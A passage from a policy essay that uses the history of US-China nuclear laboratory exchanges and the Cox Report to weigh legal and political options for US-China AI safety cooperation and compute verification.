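### How Washington narrowed the agenda

Prindle traces the program to a July 1994 request from Robert Einhorn, a State Department official. Hecker replies that it "wasn't quite that simple", because Einhorn was approving what scientists had prepared through more than a decade of visits. Both accounts are probably right, since the scientists had created the opportunity but could not use it without Einhorn's letter.

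The letter also set limits on the cooperation. In October the Chinese had listed eight possible subjects, including accelerators, shock-wave physics and the safeguarding of nuclear material. Hecker wanted to begin with basic science, which he considered the best way to build trust, and he also wanted to include warhead safety. The State Department restricted the first projects to arms control and nonproliferation. A group of officials from six parts of the government, including the Pentagon and the National Security Council, reviewed the laboratories' contacts. Curtis supported a freer program, but most officials in Washington worried about Chinese espionage and about China's possible links to the missile and nuclear programs of Pakistan and North Korea.

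The Energy Department then brought in its other laboratories, and China brought in its civilian ones. Los Alamos lost the close ties it had built with China's weapons scientists.

Both sides called the program unofficial, and no government officials took part in the exchanges. But Prindle also reports that COSTIND funded the Chinese academy's part and had the final say on it until 1998. The unofficial label made it easier for scientists to talk, but each government could still stop them.

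The United States and China each paid for their own contributions, which makes the program a closer parallel to two rich AI rivals than anything the Americans did in Russia. Workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. At an August 1997 workshop in Beijing, American scientists explained how they helped their government control nuclear exports, and 18 specialists traveled 28 hours from Mianyang to hear them. China issued new rules on such exports the same week. The workshop reached some of the people who would have to apply those rules, though it cannot have caused them.

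The Chinese also turned down some proposals. In 1996 the Americans suggested jointly recording the seismic waves from mining explosions in both countries. The weapons academy answered that this was outside its scope, and the institute that had run China's nuclear tests feared that the recordings would let others work out the yields of past tests. The fear was reasonable, since American seismologists had needed this kind of regional data to correct their estimates of Soviet tests.

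The main project was a week-long demonstration in June 1998 at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, the civilian institute in Beijing. It showed Chinese officials and nuclear managers how to protect and account for bomb material in a vault-like room. The Chinese supplied the room, the material and the measuring instruments, while the Americans supplied the sensors, a computer display for entries and alarms, and the accounting software. Los Alamos was already planning wider scientific work, which it hoped would build enough trust to discuss warhead safety.

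### The accusations of 1999

In 1995 a Chinese informant walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China held detailed information on the W88, a modern American submarine warhead. The Energy Department's counterintelligence chief blamed spying and poor security at the weapons laboratories.

Few people outside the government knew of this until Congress began investigating whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. According to CISAC's *The Cox Committee Report*, the House of Representatives set up a committee for that inquiry in June 1998 under Christopher Cox, a Republican from California. The committee extended its inquiry to the laboratories in October. One of its members, John Spratt, wrote in the Arms Control Association's *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective* that it heard testimony on the W88 in November and December. He considered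 the record on this subject thin because time was so short.

The committee finished its classified report on 3 January 1999 and published a censored version on 25 May. The text on GovInfo, the US government's document archive, claims that China had stolen classified information on all of the most advanced American thermonuclear warheads. The methods it lists include espionage, reading published research and "extensive interactions" with laboratory scientists.

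On 6 March, between those dates, the New York Times reported a breach at Los Alamos. Two days later the government announced that it had fired Wen Ho Lee, a Chinese American scientist there. Prosecutors later charged him with moving large amounts of restricted data to an easily accessible computer, but never with giving it to China. They persuaded a judge to hold him in solitary confinement. Lee pleaded guilty to one felony count, and the judge apologized and released him. The Times later admitted that it had trusted its government sources too much. Hecker calls Lee's security violations egregious but maintains that nobody has ever proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos.

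China's government cut off all contact with the Energy Department's laboratories, while American agencies and Congress strongly discouraged contact from their side.

### Did the secrets leak through the exchanges?

US intelligence agencies concluded that China had acquired at least basic design information on several modern American warheads, including the W88, through espionage, and that this had probably accelerated its work on future weapons. The director of central intelligence, George Tenet, presented their damage assessment on 21 April 1999, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*. The unclassified conclusions, reproduced in the Arms Control Association's *Key Findings of the Intelligence Community Damage Assessment*, also say that China was more likely to have used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. The agencies had seen no new Chinese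 deployment that resulted from it.

A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the assessment and agreed with it. Hecker attributes the assessment's findings to the panel, but the panel itself added only a short list of observations. The CIA's *Introductory Note from the Review Panel* (1999) calls for a separate assessment of American contacts with Chinese and Russian weapons specialists. The panel did not want concern about secrets to obscure the value of those contacts for safety, control of weapons and nonproliferation.

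The agencies counted contact with foreign scientists among China's sources, along with espionage, publications, press leaks and China's own research, but they could not determine how much each had contributed. The W88 information cannot have come from the workshops, because the informant produced his evidence in 1995 and the workshops began in 1996. It could still have come from earlier visits.

The laboratories defended the way they had run the exchanges. A Livermore report, *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* (1999), rejects the suggestion that the meetings were uncontrolled and describes "elaborate controls" that applied from the beginning. Livermore was defending itself, and one of its physicists, Marco Di Capua, also wrote the chapter on the exchanges in a broader critique from Stanford, *The Cox Committee Report*, by Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues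 (1999). The Stanford group found factual errors and unsupported conclusions in the Cox Report. Stanford Magazine's *On Chinese Spying, They Beg to Differ* adds that the Cox committee had no nuclear weapons experts among its members. Wolfgang Panofsky, who had directed Stanford's particle accelerator and knew many Chinese physicists, pointed out in *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation* that the committee had counted the costs of scientific contact without weighing them against the benefits.

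The critics argued that Congress had helped end a program without establishing that it had leaked anything, but they did not show that the exchanges had been harmless. Cox's office published a reply to Panofsky.

### The letter that Washington would not write

By late 2003 relations between the two governments were good again, and the attacks of September 2001 had given both a reason to worry about nuclear terrorism. Linton Brooks, who headed the agency in charge of the American weapons laboratories, wrote to General Qian that the Energy Department was willing to resume cooperation. Hecker met Hu in Beijing in January 2004 and learned that the letter was not enough, because Qian also wanted it to state that past cooperation had been legal and had benefited both countries.

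Brooks tried several times in 2005 and 2006 to get the Bush administration to agree that the work had been beneficial as well as legal. Officials would agree only that it had been legal, because they still believed what the Cox Report had implied. Brooks eventually told Hecker that the Chinese would have to get over it.

The accusations were personal for Qian and Hu. Chinese media had spread them, and many readers concluded that China's famous weapons scientists had merely copied American work. Some of the scientists found that even their relatives and friends believed this. The Chinese government tried to restore their reputations by awarding medals at a large public ceremony. A Chinese rebuttal from July 1999, posted online by the Federation of American Scientists (1999), treats the charge as an insult to Chinese scientists' creativity. Qian was asking Washington to withdraw the insult,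 but the administration was unwilling to contradict Congress.

Even the right letter might not have revived the old program. Hu told Hecker that only about 100 of his academy's 20,000 employees worked on nuclear material security and related subjects. The academy had to maintain its warheads without testing them, so it mainly wanted joint work in basic science, whereas Washington was most comfortable with joint work on security. Hu also expected officials to play a key part in any future program, and his colleagues had explicit instructions not to use the term "lab-to-lab".

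Barack Obama supported resuming the exchanges when he ran for president, but his administration did not write the letter either. In 2014 Hui Zhang proposed restarting the exchanges with less sensitive activities, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014). The weapons laboratories have not resumed their program.

### The contacts that continued

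The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear power plants, kept working with its Chinese counterparts, and one of its commissioners visited China in 2001. The Energy Department's laboratories returned in 2005 with another demonstration at the civilian institute in Beijing. Before the 2008 Olympics, American and Chinese specialists improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material. The two countries also set up a nuclear security training centre near Beijing, which opened in 2016.

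Hecker believes this civilian work greatly improved security at all of China's nuclear sites, including military ones. That claim is harder to support than his admission that the Americans, having lost their direct connection to the weapons complex, do not know how much it adopted.

Academic contact never stopped. The Chinese weapons academy kept meeting American scholars and a committee of the US National Academies in Track 1.5 talks, which bring officials and private experts together. John Lewis, a Stanford political scientist, had written a history of China's bomb, and the Cox Report did not affect his relations with the bomb's designers. Lewis made Hecker's return to Beijing possible.

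After Hecker moved to Stanford in 2005, he organized workshops with many of the people he had hoped to meet through Los Alamos. From 2014 the workshops took place at Stanford's centre at Peking University and covered nuclear terrorism, the tracing of smuggled material and North Korea's weapons. Most of the Chinese analysts came from the weapons academy's institute in Beijing, and specialists from Sandia joined the American side. Employees of two state weapons laboratories could still work together when a university invited them.

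After 2013 Beijing severely restricted its specialists' foreign travel, so most of the seminars had to be held in China. In a 2020 review cited by Hecker, Brad Roberts of Livermore concluded that the Track 1.5 talks helped each side understand the other but produced no lasting change in policy and did little to reduce mistrust.

### The end of the US–Russian work

The Russian channel closed in stages. When the Nunn–Lugar agreement lapsed in June 2013, a narrower arrangement replaced it. This ended the Pentagon's dismantlement work in Russia but let the Energy Department continue its work on nuclear material security. That September the two governments signed an agreement on nuclear research, which offered the laboratories a way to work together as scientific partners instead of as donor and recipient.

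The research agreement had little chance to work. Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, and the US Energy Department soon suspended much of its nuclear cooperation with Russia. At the end of that year, Russian officials told the Americans they would accept no more help securing nuclear material in Russia. Russia suspended the agreement in October 2016 as American sanctions tightened.

In November 2021, five months after Presidents Biden and Putin agreed to hold talks on strategic stability, Noah Mayhew, a researcher at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, proposed reviving the laboratory cooperation. He argued in an article for the Arms Control Association that the laboratories should begin work on verification at once, because political will tends to run out before the technology is ready. His example was a plan that the United States, Russia and the International Atomic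 Energy Agency pursued from 1996 to 2002 to place surplus bomb material under international inspection without revealing weapons secrets. American and Russian scientists kept working on the inspection equipment, but did not demonstrate a prototype that could satisfy both countries' security officials until 2010.

Mayhew suggested joint research on radiation measurements, satellite images and tamper-evident records of the data the countries exchanged. He called this a relatively easy first step, but acknowledged that it required more trust than the two countries still had. He wanted the official talks to create some of that trust first. This is a problem for his proposal, because laboratory cooperation is of limited use for building trust if it can't begin without it.

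Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine three months later, and the strategic stability talks stopped. In June 2022 the White House announced that the US government would wind down research with Russian state institutions and their employees. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* describes how the rupture spread to arms control when Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. The treaty expired in 2026.

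Russia's weapons laboratories kept working with the Chinese academy, their partner since 1992. In May 1993, a team from VNIITF went to Mianyang to calibrate sensors for high-pressure experiments. Hecker found evidence in Russian publications of close cooperation ever since, mainly on science relevant to nuclear weapons. In June 2020, the academy sent medical supplies to the Russian laboratories' towns with a letter about their long friendship.

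### "Containment Breach"

The old suspicions resurfaced in Congress on 17 December 2025, when the House Select Committee on China published *Containment Breach*. According to the Taipei Times (2025), the report accuses China of using research partnerships funded by the Energy Department to gain technology for its military. *Containment Breach* presents the Cox Report as an early warning that the department ignored.

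Investigators counted about 4,350 research papers from June 2023 to June 2025 that had Energy Department support and involved Chinese institutions. About half had partners in what they call China's defence research and industrial base. Nearly 2,000 Chinese nationals were working in the department's laboratories in 2025. One Stanford professor who worked at a national laboratory also held a position with a subsidiary of the Chinese weapons academy. The committee's chairman has introduced a bill to deny federal science funding to researchers who collaborate with adversary-controlled institutions that pose a security risk. In a reply quoted by Klepper and Tang of the Associated Press, the Chinese embassy accuses American politicians of stretching the meaning of national security to obstruct normal research.

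The number of papers is weak evidence of lost secrets. The investigators count any university that China's defence industry regulator helps to administer as part of the defence base, and anyone can read a published paper. But the committee argues that open research can itself help China build weapons. It also cites an analysis that identified more than 160 former Los Alamos scientists who had returned to China, some of them to do military work on hypersonic weapons and quieter submarines.

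Hecker thinks the report "sounds alarmingly like the Cox Report". He objects that the committee ignores how far China has already advanced on its own. He argues that the United States should protect the technologies in which it still leads, but concentrate on staying ahead instead of slowing China down. This is a sensible general strategy, but he does not examine the committee's individual cases, some of which look serious.

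Hecker's own history partly supports the committee's case. Energy Department executives had told investigators that Chinese researchers would see how advanced the American laboratories were, then go home and discourage their colleagues from competing. Hecker describes nearly the opposite. He thinks the visitors mainly studied how Americans organized research, and the weapons academy later rebuilt itself along American lines, with its own graduate school and large experimental facilities. He sees this as evidence of China's ability, since most of the rebuilding came after the exchanges ended. An opponent of contact could reply that the visits had supplied the model.

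### Did state ownership make the channels fragile?

A state channel can last as long as both governments want it to, so state ownership alone does not explain which channels broke. The American and Chinese nuclear regulators are government bodies too, and their contacts continued. The Russian and Chinese weapons laboratories have cooperated for three decades, though they are as secret and as closely tied to the state as any.

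Government ownership of the laboratories did affect how the American–Chinese program ended, and it helps explain why nobody could repair it. Because the administration had approved Los Alamos's contacts, an accusation against the laboratory also implicated the administration, which gave the opposition in Congress a reason to pursue it. Afterwards the laboratories could not simply resume work, because they belonged to governments, and Beijing wanted a statement about the past that Washington would not make. Lewis did not need such a statement. State ownership was also part of the reason Russian institutions lost American partners in 2022.

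The episode also weakens one argument for state programs, that governments already know how to decide what a rival may see. The laboratories had rules, an oversight group in Washington and a deliberately modest agenda, but these did not protect them when the accusations came. The controls may well have kept secrets safe, but Congress had little reason to take the laboratories' word for it and was not persuaded.

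Private contact lasted longer but could not replace the official work. The Stanford workshops never installed alarms in a military storehouse, and the Americans lost one of their few ways of learning about China's weapons complex just as it began to modernize. A state AI program could similarly choose to let its scientists discuss substantive subjects, accepting that one scandal might end the talks, or leave the talks to universities and learn less. It could also do both, using the universities to keep its scientists in touch if the official channel closed. Qian's demand suggests a further precaution. Before the work begins, both governments could sign a statement confirming that it is legal and explaining what each expects to gain, since neither may be willing to do so after an accusation.

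## Would state ownership remove the obstacles that AI companies face?

An American AI company that wanted to work on safety with a Chinese developer would need export licences for some of what it shared, and would want to keep its most valuable methods secret. It would also need both governments to tolerate the contact. State ownership would remove some of these obstacles but would put the program under laws that apply only to government bodies. Congress has already used such laws to restrict what American space scientists and nuclear laboratories can do with China.

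### Contact between the two countries in 2026

AI companies have met Chinese specialists privately for several years. In 2023 scientists from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere discussed AI risks in Geneva with experts from Tsinghua University and other Chinese institutions. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the Chinese developer Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, signed the same voluntary safety commitments as the leading American companies.

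The companies are much more guarded about their newest models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown weaknesses in software, and it set up a program to help selected organizations protect their systems. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that the program grew to 150 organizations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to the model.

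Government testing institutes have even less contact. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), belongs to the Commerce Department. Its nearest Chinese counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a group of existing institutions that includes Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Governments launched an international network of safety institutes in November 2024 without China. CAISI has tested DeepSeek's models, but it did not need the company's help because DeepSeek had published the weights. Chinese testers cannot do the same with closed American models.

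China's state-backed laboratories can publish openly, as the Shanghai laboratory did in 2025 with a framework for managing frontier AI risks, but working with them directly can be harder. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department added the Beijing Academy to its Entity List, so anyone sending it goods or unpublished technology covered by American export rules now needs a licence.

Official talks resumed in September 2026, led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes them as part of a round of trade consultations. Days later Trump and Xi agreed to establish a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which differ mainly in that the White House wrote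 "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where Beijing wrote "AI".

The two sides planned the next exchange for November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes a speech on 10 November in which Bessent said he expected them to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI, but according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement included the agreement.

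UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the governments had set the AI dialogue for 27 November and that their trade negotiators were settling the agenda and participants. Neither government appears to have published an account of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether it took place, who attended or whether any laboratory took part.

The incident channel also lacks details. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and probably assign technical staff. An investor in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asks what counts as an incident and who would be at each end of the channel. A state-owned developer would already report to its government,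 but a law could require private companies to do the same. California passed such a law in 2025, although companies report to the state rather than the federal government.

### How the law treats each owner

Most of the obstacles apply to both kinds of owner, but not in the same way. Under American law, the main differences are these:

| Obstacle | Private company | State program |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Export Control Reform Act of 2018: the company needs a licence to give controlled technology to a Chinese national, even inside the United States | The same rules, with some exceptions for official business |
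| Competition law | Sherman Act of 1890: no agreements with competitors that unreasonably restrain trade | Does not apply to a government agency, but might apply to its contractors |
| Trade secrets | The company may disclose its own secrets, subject to its contracts and its directors' duties | Trade Secrets Act: officials may not disclose a company's confidential information without legal authority |
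| Classification | Usually none, unless the work is for the government or reveals nuclear weapons design | Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify the program's work |
| Authority to commit the state | None; the Logan Act of 1799 forbids unauthorized negotiation over disputes with a foreign government | Case–Zablocki Act: an agency must consult the secretary of state before it makes an international agreement |
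| Legislative oversight | Hearings, subpoenas and general laws | The same, plus conditions on the program's annual budget |
| Staff travel and vetting | Visas and company policy | Security clearance rules and the controlling department's orders |

Export controls already give Washington considerable power over who can use a private developer's models, without owning the company. In June 2026, as MacCarthy and Schonander describe, the government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Mythos and to Claude Fable 5, a version with additional safeguards. Anthropic then withdrew the model from public use. The government later lifted the controls on Fable 5 but limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users.

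Licensing a state program's exports would become a decision within one government. That would help if the president wanted the exchange and the departments agreed. But approval could become harder if the government began to treat frontier models as weapons. Congress suspended arms export licences for China after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, and a president would have to waive that restriction whether the exporter was a company or a government laboratory.

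State ownership has its clearest legal advantage in antitrust law. In 2004 the Supreme Court decided that this law did not apply to the US Postal Service because it was part of the government. But antitrust law is a smaller obstacle to safety work than it may seem, because exchanging test results does little to restrict trade, and since 1984 Congress has required courts to weigh the benefits of joint research against its harm to competition. A joint promise to delay new models would be more vulnerable to legal challenge, because it would limit what customers could buy.

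Washington could also protect companies without taking them over. A provision of the Defense Production Act lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives those companies a legal defence against antitrust claims. Congress would probably have to pass a more specific law to cover a long-term exchange with China.

State ownership would help less with trade secrets, because the law does not stop a company from sharing its own secrets. American courts rarely overrule directors who make an informed decision in good faith. OpenAI and Anthropic are also public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance investors' interests against a stated public purpose. Their boards could probably approve a limited safety exchange without much legal risk, though they might refuse for commercial reasons.

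A state program that used the companies' technology could have less legal freedom to share it than the companies do. An official who disclosed a company's methods without legal authority could go to prison. The company might also be able to claim compensation, since the Supreme Court held in 1984 that the government can violate the Constitution by revealing trade secrets it promised to protect. A government that bought the technology outright would avoid this problem, but most proposals for a national project would leave the companies as partners or contractors.

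Classification would restrict a state program more than it restricts private companies. Officials can normally classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produced for it. Much of what AI companies now discuss as commercial research could therefore be classified if a state program produced it. Officials could still release it to China, but they would have to justify doing so under a disclosure policy meant mainly for allies.

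State ownership also does not ensure that the right people attend talks. At the US–China talks in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. MacCarthy and Schonander say the talks drifted into politics and trade because of this mismatch. Both delegations already represented their states, so state ownership of the developers would not have changed much unless the governments had also agreed on whom to send.

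The difference between state and private ownership is smaller in China. Its Export Control Law and state secrets law apply to companies as well as public institutions, and exporters of certain AI technologies need government permission. In early 2025 Chinese authorities reportedly advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. A Chinese company could therefore need almost as much official permission as a state laboratory, even if it chose its own research.

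### NASA and the Wolf Amendment

Congress can restrict a government program's foreign contacts if it distrusts them, as it did to NASA with the Wolf Amendment. Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for NASA's budget, objected to Chinese espionage and human rights abuses. Congress added his restriction to a spending law in April 2011 and has included versions of it in later laws. It bars NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China or Chinese-owned companies, and from hosting official Chinese visitors, unless Congress specifically authorizes it.

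The restriction also covers the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which helps coordinate American AI policy. The office still took part in official talks with China in May 2011. The Justice Department argued that Congress could not constitutionally stop the president from using his science advisers for diplomacy. Congress's auditors disagreed and found that the office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on the talks. Even the president's own staff, then, may not be free to carry out his foreign policy. However, the restriction does not cover the Treasury, which leads the current AI dialogue.

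Later versions of the amendment allow an exception if NASA consults the FBI and certifies to Congress that an activity will not transfer sensitive technology or involve officials responsible for human rights abuses. NASA used this route in 2019 to coordinate observations of a Chinese landing on the far side of the Moon, and again in 2023 to let NASA-funded scientists apply to study rocks that a Chinese spacecraft had brought back. Contact is therefore possible, but NASA has to justify each case to Congress in advance, which works poorly for scientists who need to answer a colleague's question the same day.

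Officials may also be more cautious than the law requires, because an employee risks much more by admitting the wrong visitor than by refusing a harmless one. In 2013 NASA staff turned away Chinese scientists from an astronomy conference at one of the agency's research centres in California. Several American astronomers decided to boycott the conference. Wolf pointed out that his amendment covered bilateral activities and official visitors, not individuals at an international conference, and NASA reversed the decision.

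Nanoracks, a Houston company that arranged research on the International Space Station, agreed in 2015 to fly a DNA experiment from the Beijing Institute of Technology. The university paid Nanoracks as a commercial customer, so NASA did not have to enter a bilateral program with China. The experiment reached the station in June 2017. This is good evidence that a private company can sometimes do what a government agency cannot, though Nanoracks still needed NASA to allow the flight.

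Private space companies also face political restrictions. Export controls have long kept American companies from launching their satellites on Chinese rockets. Those controls apply to particular goods and technology, whereas the Wolf Amendment restricts a government agency, NASA, in cooperating with China on any subject. A state AI program would be exposed to both kinds of restriction.

### Visitors to the Energy Department's laboratories

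Congress restricted the weapons laboratories more directly in the annual defence law it passed in December 2024. Since April 2025, citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea have needed a waiver from the Energy Department's leadership to enter the non-public areas of Los Alamos, Livermore or Sandia. A Chinese specialist would need this waiver to repeat the visits of the 1990s, even to discuss an unclassified subject.

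A state AI program would have more freedom to host foreign researchers at one of the Energy Department's civilian laboratories than at Los Alamos. The civilian laboratories review each foreign visitor under departmental orders, with additional checks for certain countries, and many Chinese nationals still work there. But the department could tighten those orders without Congress. NASA tightened its own rules this way in September 2025, when it barred Chinese nationals, including those with valid American visas, from its buildings and networks.

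No equivalent law bars Chinese nationals from an AI company's offices. American developers employ many researchers born in China, some of whom are still Chinese citizens. If the US government nationalized a developer and applied the weapons laboratories' rules, it would have to exclude some of the people who know its models best. It could write milder rules, but the senators who want Chinese researchers out of the Genesis Mission would probably oppose them.

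Supporters' arguments for official contact may also worry Congress. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former US officials see safety talks as a source of insight into Chinese advances and vulnerabilities. This is a reasonable argument for US participation, but a member of Congress could conclude that Chinese delegates would come for the same purpose. This suspicion would be hard for a state program to escape because its scientists would also hold government secrets.

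### Companies with a government licence

Washington could leave AI companies in private hands and license them to take part in a defined exchange. It has done something similar for technical standards. After the Commerce Department put the Chinese equipment maker Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, American companies were unsure whether they could still work with its engineers in international standards bodies, and some withdrew. In June 2020 the department issued a rule that let American companies release certain technology for standards work without individual licences. In 2022 it extended the permission to standards work with other organizations on the list.

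The rule kept the restrictions on ordinary trade with Huawei but made fairly clear what engineers could discuss. An AI licence could likewise cover particular subjects and exclude model weights and training code. The main advantage of such a licence is that the people who know the models could talk without waiting for an official to approve every exchange. But standards work is easier to license because its results are meant for publication, while safety research may concern methods that a developer wants to keep secret.

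The company still could not make promises for its government, and officials could withdraw the licence at any time. The company could also choose subjects that served its own interests or omit embarrassing failures. Licensing would therefore work best for research in which neither government needed an official guarantee from the other.

### A testing institute as the go-between

CAISI could deal with China on the companies' behalf. It has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024 that let it test models before and after release, so its staff know more about unreleased systems than most diplomats do. It could speak officially because it is a government institute, and unlike a developer, it has no competing product. Triolo also suggests that existing safety institutes could staff the incident channel.

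But an institute depends on companies for access to their models. It could not share their confidential findings with China without their consent, and if it shared them carelessly, the companies might stop cooperating. Its staff may also lack recent experience of building a frontier system. CAISI could explain how it runs a test, but might have to ask the developer why a safeguard failed.

MacCarthy and Schonander want the talks to include experts from government agencies. Under their proposal, each country would share its practices without making its own safety measures conditional on the other's. Triolo also wants people with laboratory experience to take part. His version seems better suited to technical problems, because agency experts know mainly what the companies have shown them. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) proposes that the dialogue next discuss what developers must do before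 they release a system, and it would be odd to settle that without people who build such systems.

China's lack of a matching institute is a smaller problem than it seems, because the Chinese association brings together universities and laboratories with technical knowledge. It is less clear whether the association can speak for the Chinese government. The two governments could solve this by each naming one responsible official and letting the technical members vary with the subject.

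### A national AI laboratory under contract

In an AI laboratory organized like Los Alamos, the government would own the models and the computers while a contractor employed the researchers. This would settle who could release the work and might let the laboratory pay more than the civil service does. Congress also allows the nuclear weapons laboratories to spend 5 to 7 percent of their budgets on research of their own choice, so a director could put some money into a new project before officials agreed to a large program.

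A contract alone would not give a laboratory much independence from Washington. Contractors run 16 of the Energy Department's 17 laboratories, including all three weapons laboratories, but the law on foreign visitors still applies to those laboratories, and the department can write its orders into the contracts. A new AI laboratory would also need the kind of permission that officials gave the weapons laboratories in the early 1990s, when the political climate was much more favourable to contact with Russia than it is now to contact with China.

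### A joint American–Chinese laboratory

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that the two countries build frontier AI together. Goldstein and Salib think disarmament is unrealistic because each country would lose AI's enormous civilian benefits as well as its military uses. Sharing should be easier, since copying a model costs almost nothing and the owner keeps the original. But if both governments promised to share their best models, each would have to trust the other not to hand over an inferior one and develop a better one in secret.

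The proposed solution is a joint laboratory that stays ahead of all others, so that each government knows it already has access to the best system. It would merge a leading American developer with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI with DeepSeek, perhaps under a name like OpenSeek. Both governments would direct their AI investment to it. The laboratory would train one base model and adapt separate versions to each country's politics and values. The governments would also split the computing power for running the models roughly equally, because a country with far fewer chips could run far fewer copies.

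A joint laboratory would largely remove the problem of deciding what to show the other side, since researchers from both countries would develop the model together. It would also give them a reason to take time over safety, because neither country would fall behind the other by waiting. But it would not fully solve the problem of trust. Either government could take what its researchers had learned and continue the work in secret with additional chips. The joint laboratory would stay ahead only if both governments kept their promise to invest in it and not in a hidden competitor, and they would need some way to check this.

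An equal division of computing power would require Washington to abandon almost all of its current restrictions on AI business with China. Treasury rules in force since January 2025 prohibit Americans from entering joint ventures with Chinese partners to build AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports Bessent as saying that China could not buy any chip more advanced than Nvidia's H200 and was ordering the H200 in small numbers. The Commerce Department had tightened its chip rules that week, including for overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers.

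### Combining authority with working freedom

A joint laboratory would have the most authority and perhaps the most freedom, but the two governments would first have to overcome most of the distrust it is supposed to address. One government could start contractor operation alone, but the companies' researchers would then come under the laws that now restrict the weapons laboratories. Licensed companies would have more working freedom but too little authority, while a testing institute would have the opposite problem.

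The best available arrangement is probably for the institute to lead and for company specialists to take part under a standing licence. The institute would make official statements and decide which results could go to Beijing, with the companies' consent where their secrets were involved. The licence would let the specialists hold ordinary technical conversations on agreed subjects. A similar division of labour worked well in Russia in 1995 and 1996.

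Congress could still close the channel by refusing to fund the institute's part in it. A short law authorizing a limited safety exchange would protect the channel better than a promise from the president. The Wolf Amendment similarly allows work that Congress has specifically approved. Such a law would be difficult to pass while many members want to reduce China's access to American AI, but the president would have the same argument with Congress if the government nationalized the developers, and Congress would then control their budgets as well.

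## What could AI laboratories test together?

In the Joint Verification Experiment, American and Soviet scientists measured the yield of an explosion, which they could compare with a treaty limit. The nearest equivalent in AI is the amount of computation used to train a model. Developers count it in operations, the individual additions and multiplications that chips perform. Two rivals could agree on a limit for a training run and check their instruments against each other by measuring the same run.

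They could also test each other's models for dangerous abilities. But in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider the science of such tests too immature to confirm many important properties of AI systems. If two teams got different scores, they might not know whose test was at fault. Computation is easier to measure, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

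### What an AI agreement would have to check

Scher and Thiergart imagine the United States and China verifying a bilateral agreement, each expecting the other to make a well-funded attempt to cheat. A government might want to confirm where the other side's AI chips are, whether they are being used for a large training run, and whether the model it tests is the one the developer uses.

Inspectors could start locating chips immediately. They would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. This requires the host's permission but no new technology. Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. Under a method called compute accounting, a data centre keeps a record of the work its chips do, and inspectors confirm as much of it as they can. The host then has to show that the unconfirmed chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. Most of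 the tools for confirming the record would need years of development.

In *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly conclude that governments could not verify rules on data centre computation today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers will be able to spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency. Some agreements need no new tools. Governments could already verify a project that pooled their resources, or share knowledge of AI risks if the sender accepted that the recipient might misuse it.

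The verification hardware could be on the AI chip or separate from it. Some leading chips already offer confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result. Adding new features to the chips would take several years, and a rival could not rule out hidden functions, because examining a chip completely would destroy it. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about separate devices, such as monitors on network cables, which might take only months of focused work. These devices don't need the most advanced chips, so the two governments could make them together in an older factory. Scher and Thiergart also favour a secure processor that sits beside each AI chip and records what the chip does. They think engineers could design and test one version in under two years, then fit it to existing chips.

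Most of these schemes also need a data centre that both governments have inspected and neither can spy on. During training, the host would give the visitors cryptographic hashes, which are short codes calculated from its files. The hashes do not reveal the files, but the visitors can later use them to confirm that nobody has changed the files. The host would then open selected files in the neutral data centre, where agreed software would check them and report only whether they complied. Harack and colleagues list a realistic plan for such a centre among the research still to be done.

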